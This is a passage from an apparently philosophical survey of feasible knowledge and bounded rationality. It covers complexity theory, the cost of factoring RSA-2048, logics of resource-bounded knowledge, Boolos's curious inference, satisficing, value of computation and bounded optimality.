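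This suggestion fits people who have not yet put the axioms and the question together. It is harder to apply to a number theorist who understands the topic and has kept both in a single frame of mind for years without finding a proof. She still has to find one to know the answer, and none of these models determines how much work that will take.

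## Computational cost and what is knowable in practice

Turing's theory of computability separates the problems that some algorithm can solve from the undecidable ones, which no algorithm can solve. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, compares how much time and memory the solvable problems need. These differences don't matter for an ideal reasoner, but a bounded agent can solve some of these problems in a fraction of a second and would need longer than the age of the universe to solve others.

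### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theorists rarely study one question at a time. They take a class of questions, such as "what is the product of these two numbers?", and ask how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the question. Suppose that one algorithm takes n² steps and another takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that carries out a billion steps per second:

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
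|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

On a computer a thousand times faster, the n² algorithm could handle questions roughly 32 times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle questions only about ten digits longer.

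An algorithm's running time is polynomial if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if adding 1 to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. Computer scientists usually call polynomial-time algorithms efficient. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

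P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The problem of whether a number has a factor between 2 and k is in NP, because one division is enough to check a proposed factor. Someone who could answer such questions quickly could find the smaller factor of RSA-2048 by halving the range of possible factors about a thousand times.

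Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. No algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof in ZFC. But an algorithm can tell whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, by checking every string up to that length. This takes about 2ⁿ checks, which is too many to carry out for a proof of even 1,000 symbols. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could find the answer in a number of steps polynomial in n. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel wrote that with a fast enough algorithm, machines could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

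### The cost of factoring RSA-2048

Multiplying two 309-digit numbers takes a computer well under a second. Recovering the two numbers from their product is much harder. Trying every possible divisor could take around 10^308 divisions. The best known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, needs far fewer steps, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

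The published record is now 270 digits. Factoring the 250-digit RSA-250, which set the record in 2020, took about 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. The standard formula for the sieve's running time implies that factoring RSA-2048 would take roughly 200 billion times as much work. By this crude extrapolation, a billion cores would need about half a million years.

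Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this slow. A proof that P differs from NP would not show it, because factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP and might be easy even if those are not. If P equals NP, factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm. The main evidence that factoring is hard is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and have not published one.

The factor statement is infeasible for ordinary computers using known methods, but quantum computers, which use quantum physics to carry out certain calculations, could change that. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for them. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits (its basic units of memory) could factor a number like RSA-2048 in under a week. Nobody has announced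 a machine of that size.

Whichever is true, the factor statement or its negation, has a short proof, since anyone given the two primes can check them quickly. Whether the answer is knowable in practice therefore depends on whether a short proof only has to exist or the agent must also be able to find one.

### Knowing how to answer

In Hintikka's models, what an agent knows depends only on which sentences follow from which. Aaronson argues that people often use "know" in a different sense, which cannot be explained without mentioning how much computation is needed. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Let p′ be the next prime after that. Nobody would have called p′ a known prime, even though this description picks out exactly one number and a program could find its digits in a finite number of steps.

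Aaronson suggests that we can know the prime 2^k − 1 without knowing the next prime after it because of a difference in computational difficulty. There is an algorithm that writes out 2^k − 1 in time polynomial in the number of its digits, but nobody has one that provably finds the next prime that efficiently. Whether anyone has printed the digits doesn't explain the difference, since mathematicians would count 2^k − 1 as known, given a proof that it is prime, even if it had too many digits for any computer to store.

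Aaronson applies the same idea to an example of Stalnaker's. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but could not readily name the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether these people know that content. Aaronson proposes to look at knowing how instead. Someone who knows Spanish, or the rules of bridge, has an internal method for answering a large family of questions in a reasonable time. People have such a method for multiplication questions, such as "Is 1591 = 43 × 37?", but not for factoring questions, such as "What are the prime factors of 1591?"

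Knowing how does not lead back to omniscience the way repeating one-step inferences did. If Alice can efficiently compute two functions, she can surely compute one and then apply the other to the result, but Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that repeating this principle does not let her compute everything. He started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication and allowed a few ways of combining them, including a form of repetition in which intermediate results cannot grow too long. The functions built this way are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time, so combining efficient methods in these ways never yields a method for an inherently exponential problem.

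This is an advantage over the models based on consequence, but an agent who had every polynomial-time method would still be highly idealised. She would have methods that take n^10,000 steps and methods nobody has thought of yet. Aaronson concedes that one would still have to explain how an agent learns a new algorithm, or learns that an algorithm she already has solves a given problem.

Aaronson also raises the difficulty that one question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find trivial. He answers that a person must have a fast method for some family and also recognise that the question belongs to it. This excludes the program that simply prints the right answer about the factor statement, since nobody can tell which program that is.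 He thinks complexity theory handles the limiting case, in which questions grow without bound, but he does not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience.

### A test for logical omniscience

Logically omniscient players would never lose at tic-tac-toe and would play perfect chess. Real adults can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but no one can play perfect chess. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, complain that the usual repairs to logical omniscience cannot explain this difference. An awareness list, for instance, can leave out the perfect chess strategy, but nothing in the model measures how much harder that strategy is to find. Their own agent is like a correctly written program that has all the relevant information and rules but lacks resources.

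Their test has a weak and a strong version. A formal system passes the weak test if, whenever it proves a sentence of the form "Alice knows F", F has a proof whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of that sentence. It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from that sentence. A system that fails counts as logically omniscient, because in it Alice knows things that have no feasibly short proof, or none that she could feasibly find.

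Artemov and Kuznets use two famous theorems to explain why they measure the proof against the sentence about Alice's knowledge. Stating Fermat's last theorem did not help anyone prove it. But when the proof assistant Coq verified that four colours are enough for any map, it produced a long formal term from which another computer could reconstruct the proof. Artemov and Kuznets think an adequate claim to knowledge should include that kind of information.

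Standard logics of knowledge fail, on plausible assumptions:

1. In these logics, "Alice knows F" is one symbol longer than F, and it is provable whenever F is.
2. If such a logic passed the weak test, every provable F would have a proof of length polynomial in F itself.
3. This would include every tautology, a sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its parts. With 300 parts there are 2^300 combinations to consider.
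4. Short proofs of all tautologies would imply that NP equals co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has evidence that is quick to check. A polynomial-time method for finding the proofs would imply that P equals NP.

Most complexity theorists believe that neither equation holds. If they are right, the standard logics fail both tests. Weakening "Alice knows F" to "after some effort, Alice knows F", as the logician Ho Ngoc Duc did, doesn't help, because it leaves the amount of effort unspecified.

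Artemov and Kuznets then add that information. In one of their logics, Alice learns an axiom in one step. If she can learn A in m steps and "if A then B" in n steps, she can learn B in m + n + 1 steps. The phrase "in n steps" adds n to the length of a sentence, so a claim to know something in a million steps is more than a million symbols long. This logic passes the weak test if one measures a proof by the number of formulas in it. A logic that also records how the steps fit together passes the weak test when one counts symbols instead. If the sentence also records which axioms were used, an algorithm can rebuild the whole proof, and the logic passes the strong test. This last system is a justification logic, in which sentences state an agent's reasons along with what she knows. None of these positive results depends on an unproved conjecture.

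The systems pass partly because of how they write numbers. In ordinary digits, "1,000,000" adds only seven symbols, so a sentence containing it could be exponentially shorter than the proof it refers to. The systems also put no limit on Alice, who can still learn every theorem in some number of steps. They assign a number of steps to each theorem, but the modeller has to say how many she can take. Even so, a logic that counts steps can represent the difference between tic-tac-toe and chess, which Hintikka's cannot.

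### Belief at limited effort

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, measure effort by how deeply an agent has to reason by cases. At level 0, the agent makes only simple inferences, such as inferring q from "p or q" and "not p". At level 1, she may also pick one statement, work out what follows if it is true and what follows if it is false, and accept whatever follows in both cases. At level k, she may nest k such case splits.

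Suppose Alice believes that the bus or the train is running, that Bob will come if the bus is running, and that he will come if the train is running. At level 0 she does not yet believe that Bob will come. At level 1 she considers the case where the bus is running and the case where it is not, finds that Bob will come in both, and so believes that he will come.

If the agent's information consists of sentences in a certain simple form, a computer can determine in polynomial time what she believes at any fixed level. Every logical consequence of a finite body of information appears at some level. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the level, because k nested splits produce 2^k cases. For example, one could express the multiplication that yields RSA-2048 as many short sentences about individual binary digits. The last digit of the smaller prime would then appear at some level,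 but if that level were around 1,000, the agent would have to consider 2^1000 cases.

These agents don't meet Bjerring's standard of never missing an obvious inference. At level 0, an agent can believe "p or q" and "if p or q, then r" without believing r, although r follows in one step. At level 1 she does believe r. Klassen and colleagues therefore avoid the collapse into omniscience partly by letting their agents miss some inferences that most people would make. In return, one can calculate what their agents believe at a given level of effort, which was impossible for an agent who misses only inferences that aren't obvious.

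### Boolos's curious inference

The number of steps to a conclusion also depends on the concepts available. The logician George Boolos gave a striking example in "A Curious Inference" (1987), which Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out. Read as statements about the positive whole numbers, its premises are:

- f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
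- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
- The number 1 has property D.
- If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion that f(5, 5) has property D is obviously correct, since 1 has D and D passes from each number to the next. But f grows extremely fast. The value of f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. This makes f(4, 4) a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

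In first-order logic, "all" and "some" apply only to individual objects, here the numbers. A first-order derivation has to go up to f(5, 5) by applying the last premise again and again. Boolos estimated that, in one standard system, any derivation would contain at least f(4, 4) symbols, so no physical object could ever store one. In second-order logic, "all" and "some" also apply to properties or sets, and there is a short proof:

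1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every set that contains 1 and, for each of its members x, also contains x + 1.
2. If x is in N, so is f(1, x), because the values start at 2 and go up by 2.
3. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the same holds for n + 1, because each new value comes from applying f(n, ·) to the previous value, which is already in N.
4. So f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property D form a set of the kind described in line 1, so everything in N has property D, including f(5, 5).

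Ketland reports that the second-order proof takes less than a page when written out in full. *Boolos Curious Inference*, a computer-checked version, divides the proof into fourteen lemmas that a proof assistant quickly verifies.

No increase in computing speed could make the first-order derivation feasible, but one new concept, the collection N, makes it unnecessary. Finding such a concept can be the hard part. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the problem to programs that search for proofs in logics at least as expressive as second-order logic. The programs failed without help, but several found the necessary lemmas and completed a short proof after the researchers supplied two definitions, one of them for the property of containing 1 and being closed under adding 1.

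Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems are not a good idealisation of how people recognise logical consequences. Ketland adds everyday cases, such as the fact that if 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two share a house. Anyone can see this, but Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation that doesn't mention numbers or sets would probably exceed 100 million symbols. Counting steps, as Bjerring does and as Artemov and Kuznets do, therefore measures difficulty only relative to a set of rules and concepts. If Alice acquires a better concept, a conclusion that was out of her reach can become obvious.

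### Single questions, typical questions and vague limits

A natural objection is that results about how the number of steps grows with problem size don't show how hard a particular question is. Aaronson estimates that perfect play in ordinary chess would take about 10^60 steps. Because that number is a constant, ordinary chess is easy by the official definition, and only chess on ever larger boards is hard. The same is true of the factor statement. Aaronson replies that growth rates have been a good guide in practice. An algorithm could take 1.00000001ⁿ steps and be fast for every question anyone cares about, but such algorithms rarely turn up. He admits that nobody has fully explained why.

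The reply is hardly necessary for RSA-2048. The estimate that a billion cores would need half a million years to factor it is specific to that number and assumes the best known method. It is based on experience with smaller numbers of the same kind, and its weakness is that it doesn't rule out a faster method not yet discovered.

Another objection is that complexity theory traditionally measures the hardest questions of each length, and these may be rare. Half of all whole numbers are even, for example, and anyone can find a factor of those. Some odd numbers also have a convenient structure. Someone who notices that 1591 is 40² − 3² can factor it as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), and the same method works for a product of two very long primes if they are close enough together. Aaronson points out that theorists now also study average difficulty, on which cryptography depends. The objection is stronger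 for mathematics in general. Finding proofs is hard in the worst case if P differs from NP, yet mathematicians have found a great many. Aaronson suggests that they may favour problems with some special structure, which nobody has been able to describe. The worst-case result is therefore a poor guide to whether mathematicians can settle a given conjecture, such as Goldbach's.

Finally, "feasible" is vague. An agent who can carry out a million steps can carry out a million and one, but she can't carry out 10^300. A modeller can set an exact limit, but the choice will be somewhat arbitrary. This matters for borderline cases, such as RSA-260 in the summer of 2026. It matters much less for RSA-2048, because any sensible limit lies between the roughly 10^5 steps it takes to check a proposed factor and the more than 10^30 it would take to find one by known methods.

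### What an agent could afford to know

By a feasibility standard, a truth is knowable a priori for an agent if she could find a justification for it with her own methods and within her budget. A hypothesis is conceivable for her if she could not rule it out within that budget. For everyone who relies on ordinary computers and known methods, neither the factor statement nor its negation is now knowable in this sense, and both are conceivable, though this could change almost immediately if someone gave them the right prime.

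The halting statement takes less work to know. Running the machine would never establish that it runs forever, but someone with good a priori reasons to think ZFC consistent can infer this in a few lines. So a statement that ZFC cannot prove can take less work to know than one that ordinary arithmetic settles. We cannot estimate the work needed to settle the continuum hypothesis, because nobody has a method that is certain to settle it.

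Under a feasibility standard, unlike the ideal one, an agent may know every premise of an argument and be able to check each step, but still be unable to know the conclusion. What is feasible also changes with the available computers and concepts, and what is conceivable by this standard is often impossible. These features make a feasibility standard a poor substitute for the ideal one in Chalmers's project. The scrutability thesis is only about whether some facts determine others, however long the reasoning between them, and Aaronson himself thinks complexity theory is of little use for questions of that sort.

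Under a feasibility standard, people can also know more than they actually work out, because the standard ignores carelessness, fatigue, lack of interest and whether an answer is worth the effort. An adult who loses at tic-tac-toe has missed something they could easily have worked out, though a grandmaster who loses at chess may have missed something that no one could have worked out in time. What is feasible also depends on which tools count as the agent's own. Nobody could run the polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a number is prime on a 300-digit number in their head, and Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not.

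## Bounded-rationality models of when to stop reasoning

Alice, the agent in the models of knowledge, could find out with pencil and paper whether 432,157 is prime. It might take her an hour, and unless something depends on the answer, she has better things to do. The models of knowledge cover what follows from what she knows. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have built other models to determine which conclusions are worth the effort of working out.

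### Good enough, or best after costs

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wanted to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, who can always calculate which option is best, with an agent of limited knowledge and computing ability. Simon's agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches her aspiration level, the minimum she counts as satisfactory. Simon later called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. The seller's aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they are scarce.

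Satisficing can save a great deal of thought. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 sequences of play, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

The seller could also try to calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose there are three days left, each day's offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept the last day's offer if the house is still unsold. Waiting until the last day brings $15,000 on average, so the seller should reject $12,000 on the second day. With that rule, waiting until the second day brings $16,000 on average, so the seller should hold out for $18,000 on the first day. Simon gave a general formula for such problems, but pointed out that using it requires almost complete information about the probabilities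 of future offers. Real sellers start with a high aspiration level and adjust it as offers come in. They generally don't know what further searching would cost or gain them, and Simon saw this ignorance as the main reason to study satisficing.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971, as Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A type I rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent may therefore stop at the same point as a satisficer, but she stops because the costs of further deliberation would outweigh its benefits, and she has to be able to estimate when they would.

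### What a calculation is worth

Suppose Alice can choose between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100 if a mathematical claim is true and 0 if it is false. The claim is that the smaller prime factor of a certain number ends in 3. The number is a product of two primes and ends in 7, like RSA-2048, but is short enough for her laptop to factor. Alice's credence (degree of confidence) in the claim is 0.25, because she treats the four possible last digits as equally likely.

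Without any calculation, the bet is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her, so she should take the 40. If she factors the number first, she has a 0.25 chance of finding the claim true and winning 100, and a 0.75 chance of finding it false and taking the 40, for an average of 25 + 30 = 55. This is 15 more than she gets without calculating, so she should factor the number only if doing so costs less than 15. Factoring RSA-2048 costs far more than that, so she should take the 40. But she should pay up to 15, minus the small cost of checking it, for a slip of paper with the smaller prime on it.

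Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalised this reasoning in 1991 as the value of computation. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c to an agent with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c).

Here U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, each "max" is taken over the available actions, and b′ is the agent's beliefs after the computation. E averages over the possible values of b′, since she doesn't yet know what b′ will be. In the example the three terms are 55, 40 and the cost of factoring. Apart from its cost, a computation can't have a negative expected value, because the agent could always ignore the result and act as she would have without it. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler calls the corresponding principle about free information a piece of Bayesian lore.

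This form of the formula is called myopic because it assumes that the agent will act immediately after the computation. It can go wrong when one computation prepares for another. Suppose that factoring Alice's number costs 16, slightly too much to be worthwhile, but that for 0.5 she can test whether the smaller prime ends in 1. If it does, the claim is false and she takes the 40. If it doesn't, her credence in the claim rises to 1/3 and the bet is worth about 33, so without further computation she would still take the 40. The myopic formula therefore gives the test a net value of −0.5. But with a credence of 1/3, factoring the number would bring her 60 on average, a gain of 20 for a cost of 16. If she runs the test and factors the number only when the smaller prime doesn't end in 1, she can expect (0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 44) − 0.5 = 42.5, which is better than the 40.

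The full definition, set out in *Learning to select computations* (2017), handles this by assuming that the agent goes on computing optimally after c and subtracting the cost of everything she computes. When no computation has a positive value, she stops and takes the action that looks best. However, the full value is usually too hard to calculate. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald knew this, and that later researchers used the myopic form as an approximation. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) borrows the idea for software agents that operate computer interfaces and have to decide when to reason further, gather evidence or check a result.

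### Why a perfect reasoner never calculates

A logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from any calculation. If she knew the digits of the number and all the consequences of arithmetic, her credence in the claim would already be 0 or 1, and she would learn nothing by factoring the number. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, shows that this also applies to thinking about one's own choices. He imagines an agent at a fork who can go left, go right, or first calculate which has the higher expected utility. Calculating takes effort and ends with her going left or right, which she could have done directly. If she knows her own probabilities and utilities and everything that follows from them, she already knows the result of the calculation and would be foolish to spend effort on it.

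Alice's credence of 0.25 violates ordinary probability theory, which gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Schwarz doubts that she can simply go on maximising expected utility when deciding what to calculate, because the usual arguments for doing so concern agents whose probabilities obey the rules. The reliability of the figure of 15 therefore depends on the method that produced the 0.25.

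### The regress

Alice also had to do some arithmetic to find that factoring the number was worth 15. This took a few seconds, but in a harder case, estimating what a calculation is worth could take longer than doing the calculation. She would then have to decide whether to make the estimate, which also takes thought. If every decision had to wait for an earlier decision about how to make it, she could never start.

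Schwarz observes that someone at a fork can just go left, without first choosing a procedure for choosing. But if it is acceptable to stop there, a theory of rational deliberation has to explain why, and why it wasn't equally acceptable to skip the calculation. This regress of choosing how to choose is one of the problems discussed in Thorstad (2022), *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. He proposes separating questions about how to act from questions about how to deliberate, so that an act can be assessed without first assessing the thinking that led to it.

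Russell and Subramanian think the trouble comes from optimising one decision at a time. A chess program that was perfectly rational in Good's second sense would examine exactly the lines of play that led it to the best move it could find within the time limit. Working out which lines those are is often harder than choosing the move. They propose evaluating whole programs instead of individual moves or episodes of thought.

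### Bounded optimality

Let M be a machine and L_M the set of all programs that can run on it. Let **E** be a set of environments that the machine might face, where each environment E has a probability p(E). If the machine runs program l in environment E, a certain history results, and a utility function U measures how good that history is. The value of the program is its average over the environments:

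V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(history of E when M runs l).

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), for l in L_M.

An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it might face. Perfect rationality instead compares the agent with every possible way of responding to observations, including those that no program on that machine could carry out in time.

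This avoids the regress because the program needs no justification for how long it reasons. If it includes a procedure for deciding when to stop, the time that procedure takes counts against it like any other delay. A program that calculates the value of every computation may do worse than one that always stops after ten seconds, in which case the cruder program is more rational by this standard.

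A bounded-optimal program exists if the number of programs is finite. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

They did find optimal programs for much simpler machines that only have to choose which of a few ready-made procedures to run. In one example, three procedures give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the machine has exactly 10 seconds, it should run the slowest and get 0.7. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, for an average quality of 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and averages 0.25, and no sequence of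 the three does better.

The definition gives a strange result for a single mathematical question. If the only environment is a bet on the factor statement about RSA-2048, one of the programs "take the bet" and "take the 40" is bounded-optimal, though it wins only by luck. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, point out the same difficulty in testing whether a number is prime, if the agent may choose a program after seeing the number.

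One remedy is to evaluate programs over many bets about different numbers. No program of limited size can store all the answers, so a good one has to calculate the answer when that takes little computation and take the 40 otherwise. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard for policies that cover a family of questions rather than a single one, much like Aaronson's account of knowing how.

### Resource rationality in people

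Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain human errors. Lieder (2020) defines human rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths turn this definition into a research method. The researcher describes the problem that a mental process solves, then lists the strategies the mind could use and the resources each would take. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances benefit against resource use, and compares it with what people do.

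Anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to their starting number, is one of the errors these models are meant to explain. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 64 and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error left at the end and 3 points for the time each adjustment takes. The first four adjustments save 32, 16, 8 and 4 points. A fifth would save only 2, so the person should stop with an error of 4. If each adjustment loses 10 points instead, the person should stop after two, with an error of 16. The anchoring bias looks stronger in the second case, although the person stopped at the best point in both.

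Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this prediction in "Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment" (2018). In two experiments, people estimated quantities and could take as long as they liked. The researchers controlled what participants knew, and varied the penalties for time and error independently. Participants generated their own starting points in one experiment and received them from the researchers in the other. In both, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher.

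This is good evidence that people's biases respond to incentives, but weaker evidence that people come close to the best balance, because almost any theory on which effort is voluntary predicts changes in the same direction. To show that people are close to it, researchers also need to know which strategies people can use and how much mental effort each one takes, and they can't observe either directly.

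The philosopher Thomas Icard uses the same standard to ask when people should be expected to follow the rules of probability. In "Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis" (2018), he argues that rationality for a limited agent has to take into account how much computation its reasoning requires. He looks for conditions under which an agent that takes this into account would still reason approximately as the rules require, instead of assuming that a rational agent follows them.

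### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass treat a decision as the choice of a Turing machine. The agent's utility depends on what the machine does and on its complexity, which might be its running time, the memory it uses or how hard the machine is to find. In one of their examples, the agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. They expect many people without a computer to pass on all but easy numbers.

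If only the average payoff matters, people should pass much less often. Guessing is better for anyone whose credence differs from one half by more than 0.0005. At a credence of 0.51, for example, the expected payoff from guessing is 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20. A large number picked at random is also very unlikely to be prime, so most credences should be far from one half. A person who passes anyway must either be almost perfectly undecided or mind losing more than they like winning.

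Halpern and Pass represent an agent who doesn't know whether a number is prime by including impossible states in which composite numbers are prime, as in the impossible-worlds models of knowledge. This lets them assign a value to information that tells the agent nothing about what she cares about but makes it easier to work out. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination is 40 binary digits long. There are about a trillion possible combinations and the agent has time to try 2^20, about a million, so her chance of opening the safe is about one in a million and her expected gain is less than a dollar. If someone tells her the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining possibility and is certain to succeed. Those digits are therefore worth nearly $1,000,000 to her, although by the ordinary measure they are worth nothing, because knowing them does not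 change her probabilities for the secret number.

In games with two or more players, the stable outcomes can change if computation reduces a player's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows that if randomising reduces a player's payoff, there may be no equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays at random, every move does equally well, so a player can avoid the reduction by always playing rock. But the opponent should then always play paper, which the first player can beat with scissors, and so on.

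The effort of computation can also make cooperation stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited reasoning power know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in the last. Cooperating in the 99th round then can't benefit them later, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Real people often cooperate. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) offer an explanation based on the effort of computation. A player who wants to cooperate until just before the end has to keep count of the rounds. If the effort of counting outweighs the gain from defecting at the end, it can be better to copy the other player's last move.

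### Choosing the costs

These explanations can be too easy to produce. A modeller can make any behaviour optimal by assuming that the program behind it takes little computation and every alternative takes a lot. Halpern and Pass unintentionally illustrate how this might happen. Studies of Harvard professors found that those already enrolled in a health plan were much less likely to switch to a new option than new colleagues were to choose it. If comparing plans takes effort, someone who is fairly happy with a plan can reasonably stay in it. But the same researchers also found that people are sometimes even more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. To account for this, Halpern and Pass suppose that starting a comparison takes more effort when there are more options.

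That assumption may well be true, but it needs independent support, because the evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers could estimate the cost of comparing plans from one choice and use it to predict another, or change the cost, as in the anchoring experiments, and see whether behaviour changes by the predicted amount. The general claim that people make the best use of their resources is almost impossible to refute unless a model fixes those resources and their costs in advance.

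Another objection is that bounded optimality is an ideal that nobody can apply. To know that a chess program is the best one for an 8-megabyte computer, someone would have to compare it with 2^(2^26) others, which is much harder than playing chess. Applying the standard therefore seems to require the unlimited reasoning power that bounded optimality was meant to avoid assuming.

A defender can answer that a standard need not be usable to be correct. The machine and its environment determine which program is best, and a program can meet the standard even if no theorist has identified it. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker and more manageable property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well on hard enough problems as any program does on the original machine.

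This answer works for assessing agents from outside, but it doesn't help Alice decide when to stop. Simon had already distinguished how an agent should behave given her limitations from how her behaviour looks "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". A person can actually follow satisficing, though it is a poor definition of the best policy, whereas bounded optimality is a good definition that can be followed only on very simple machines.

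### Leaving an a priori question alone

In all of these models, it can be reasonable to remain ignorant of a truth one could work out. If factoring her number would cost Alice 20, she should take the 40 and never learn the last digit, even though she could know it a priori and her laptop could find it by the evening. Even a free calculation is worth nothing if the answer would not change what she does. If the bet had paid 35 instead of 100, she would have preferred the 40 whether or not the claim was true.

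Alice also gains little from learning the answer when she is already nearly certain of it. Suppose the bet pays 100 if the halting statement is true, and her credence in it is 0.99. She should take the bet, which is worth 99 to her. Learning the truth would raise this to (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 40) = 99.4. So for this bet alone, she should not spend more than 0.4 on settling whether ZFC is consistent.

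The same reasoning applies to impressions of what is conceivable. Suppose a head teacher has a list of staff requests for next year's timetable, and could work out by reasoning alone whether any timetable satisfies them all. It seems to her that one does, and such impressions have been right 95% of the time. If she promises to meet every request, she gains 10 if it is possible and loses 50 if it isn't. If she promises nothing, she gets 0. Relying on her impression is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 50) = 7. Checking first would bring 9.5, minus the effort of checking, so it isn't worthwhile if that effort outweighs the gain of 2.5. But if she would lose 500 by breaking a promise, relying on the impression unchecked would lose her 15.5 on average. She should then promise nothing unless she checks, which makes checking worth up to 9.5.

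What is prima facie conceivable for a reasonable person therefore depends partly on the stakes, because they affect how long she keeps looking for a contradiction. The stakes do not affect what is ideally conceivable, and an impossible timetable is still impossible even if the head teacher was right not to check it.

This matters for philosophers who judge whether something like a zombie is ideally conceivable. They can't calculate when to stop reasoning, because it is hard to say how valuable a correct answer would be to them. Stopping at a sensible point can also leave two people with opposite conclusions. Halpern and Pass describe two agents who start with slightly different leanings and receive the same evidence in the same order. Each piece takes effort to absorb, so each agent stops once she is confident enough. If the early evidence favours one answer and the later evidence favours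 the other more strongly, the agent who already leaned towards the first answer may stop before the later evidence, while the other continues and reaches the opposite conclusion. Two philosophers who work through the same arguments about zombies could end up disagreeing in this way, each with a good reason to stop, even if one more argument would have changed one of their minds.

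## Assigning probabilities to unproved statements

Alice based all her decisions about factoring on a credence of 0.25 that a certain prime ends in 3. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one knows or from logic and mathematics alone. Her credence seems sensible, but it violates standard probability theory.

### Where the 1/4 comes from, and what is wrong with it

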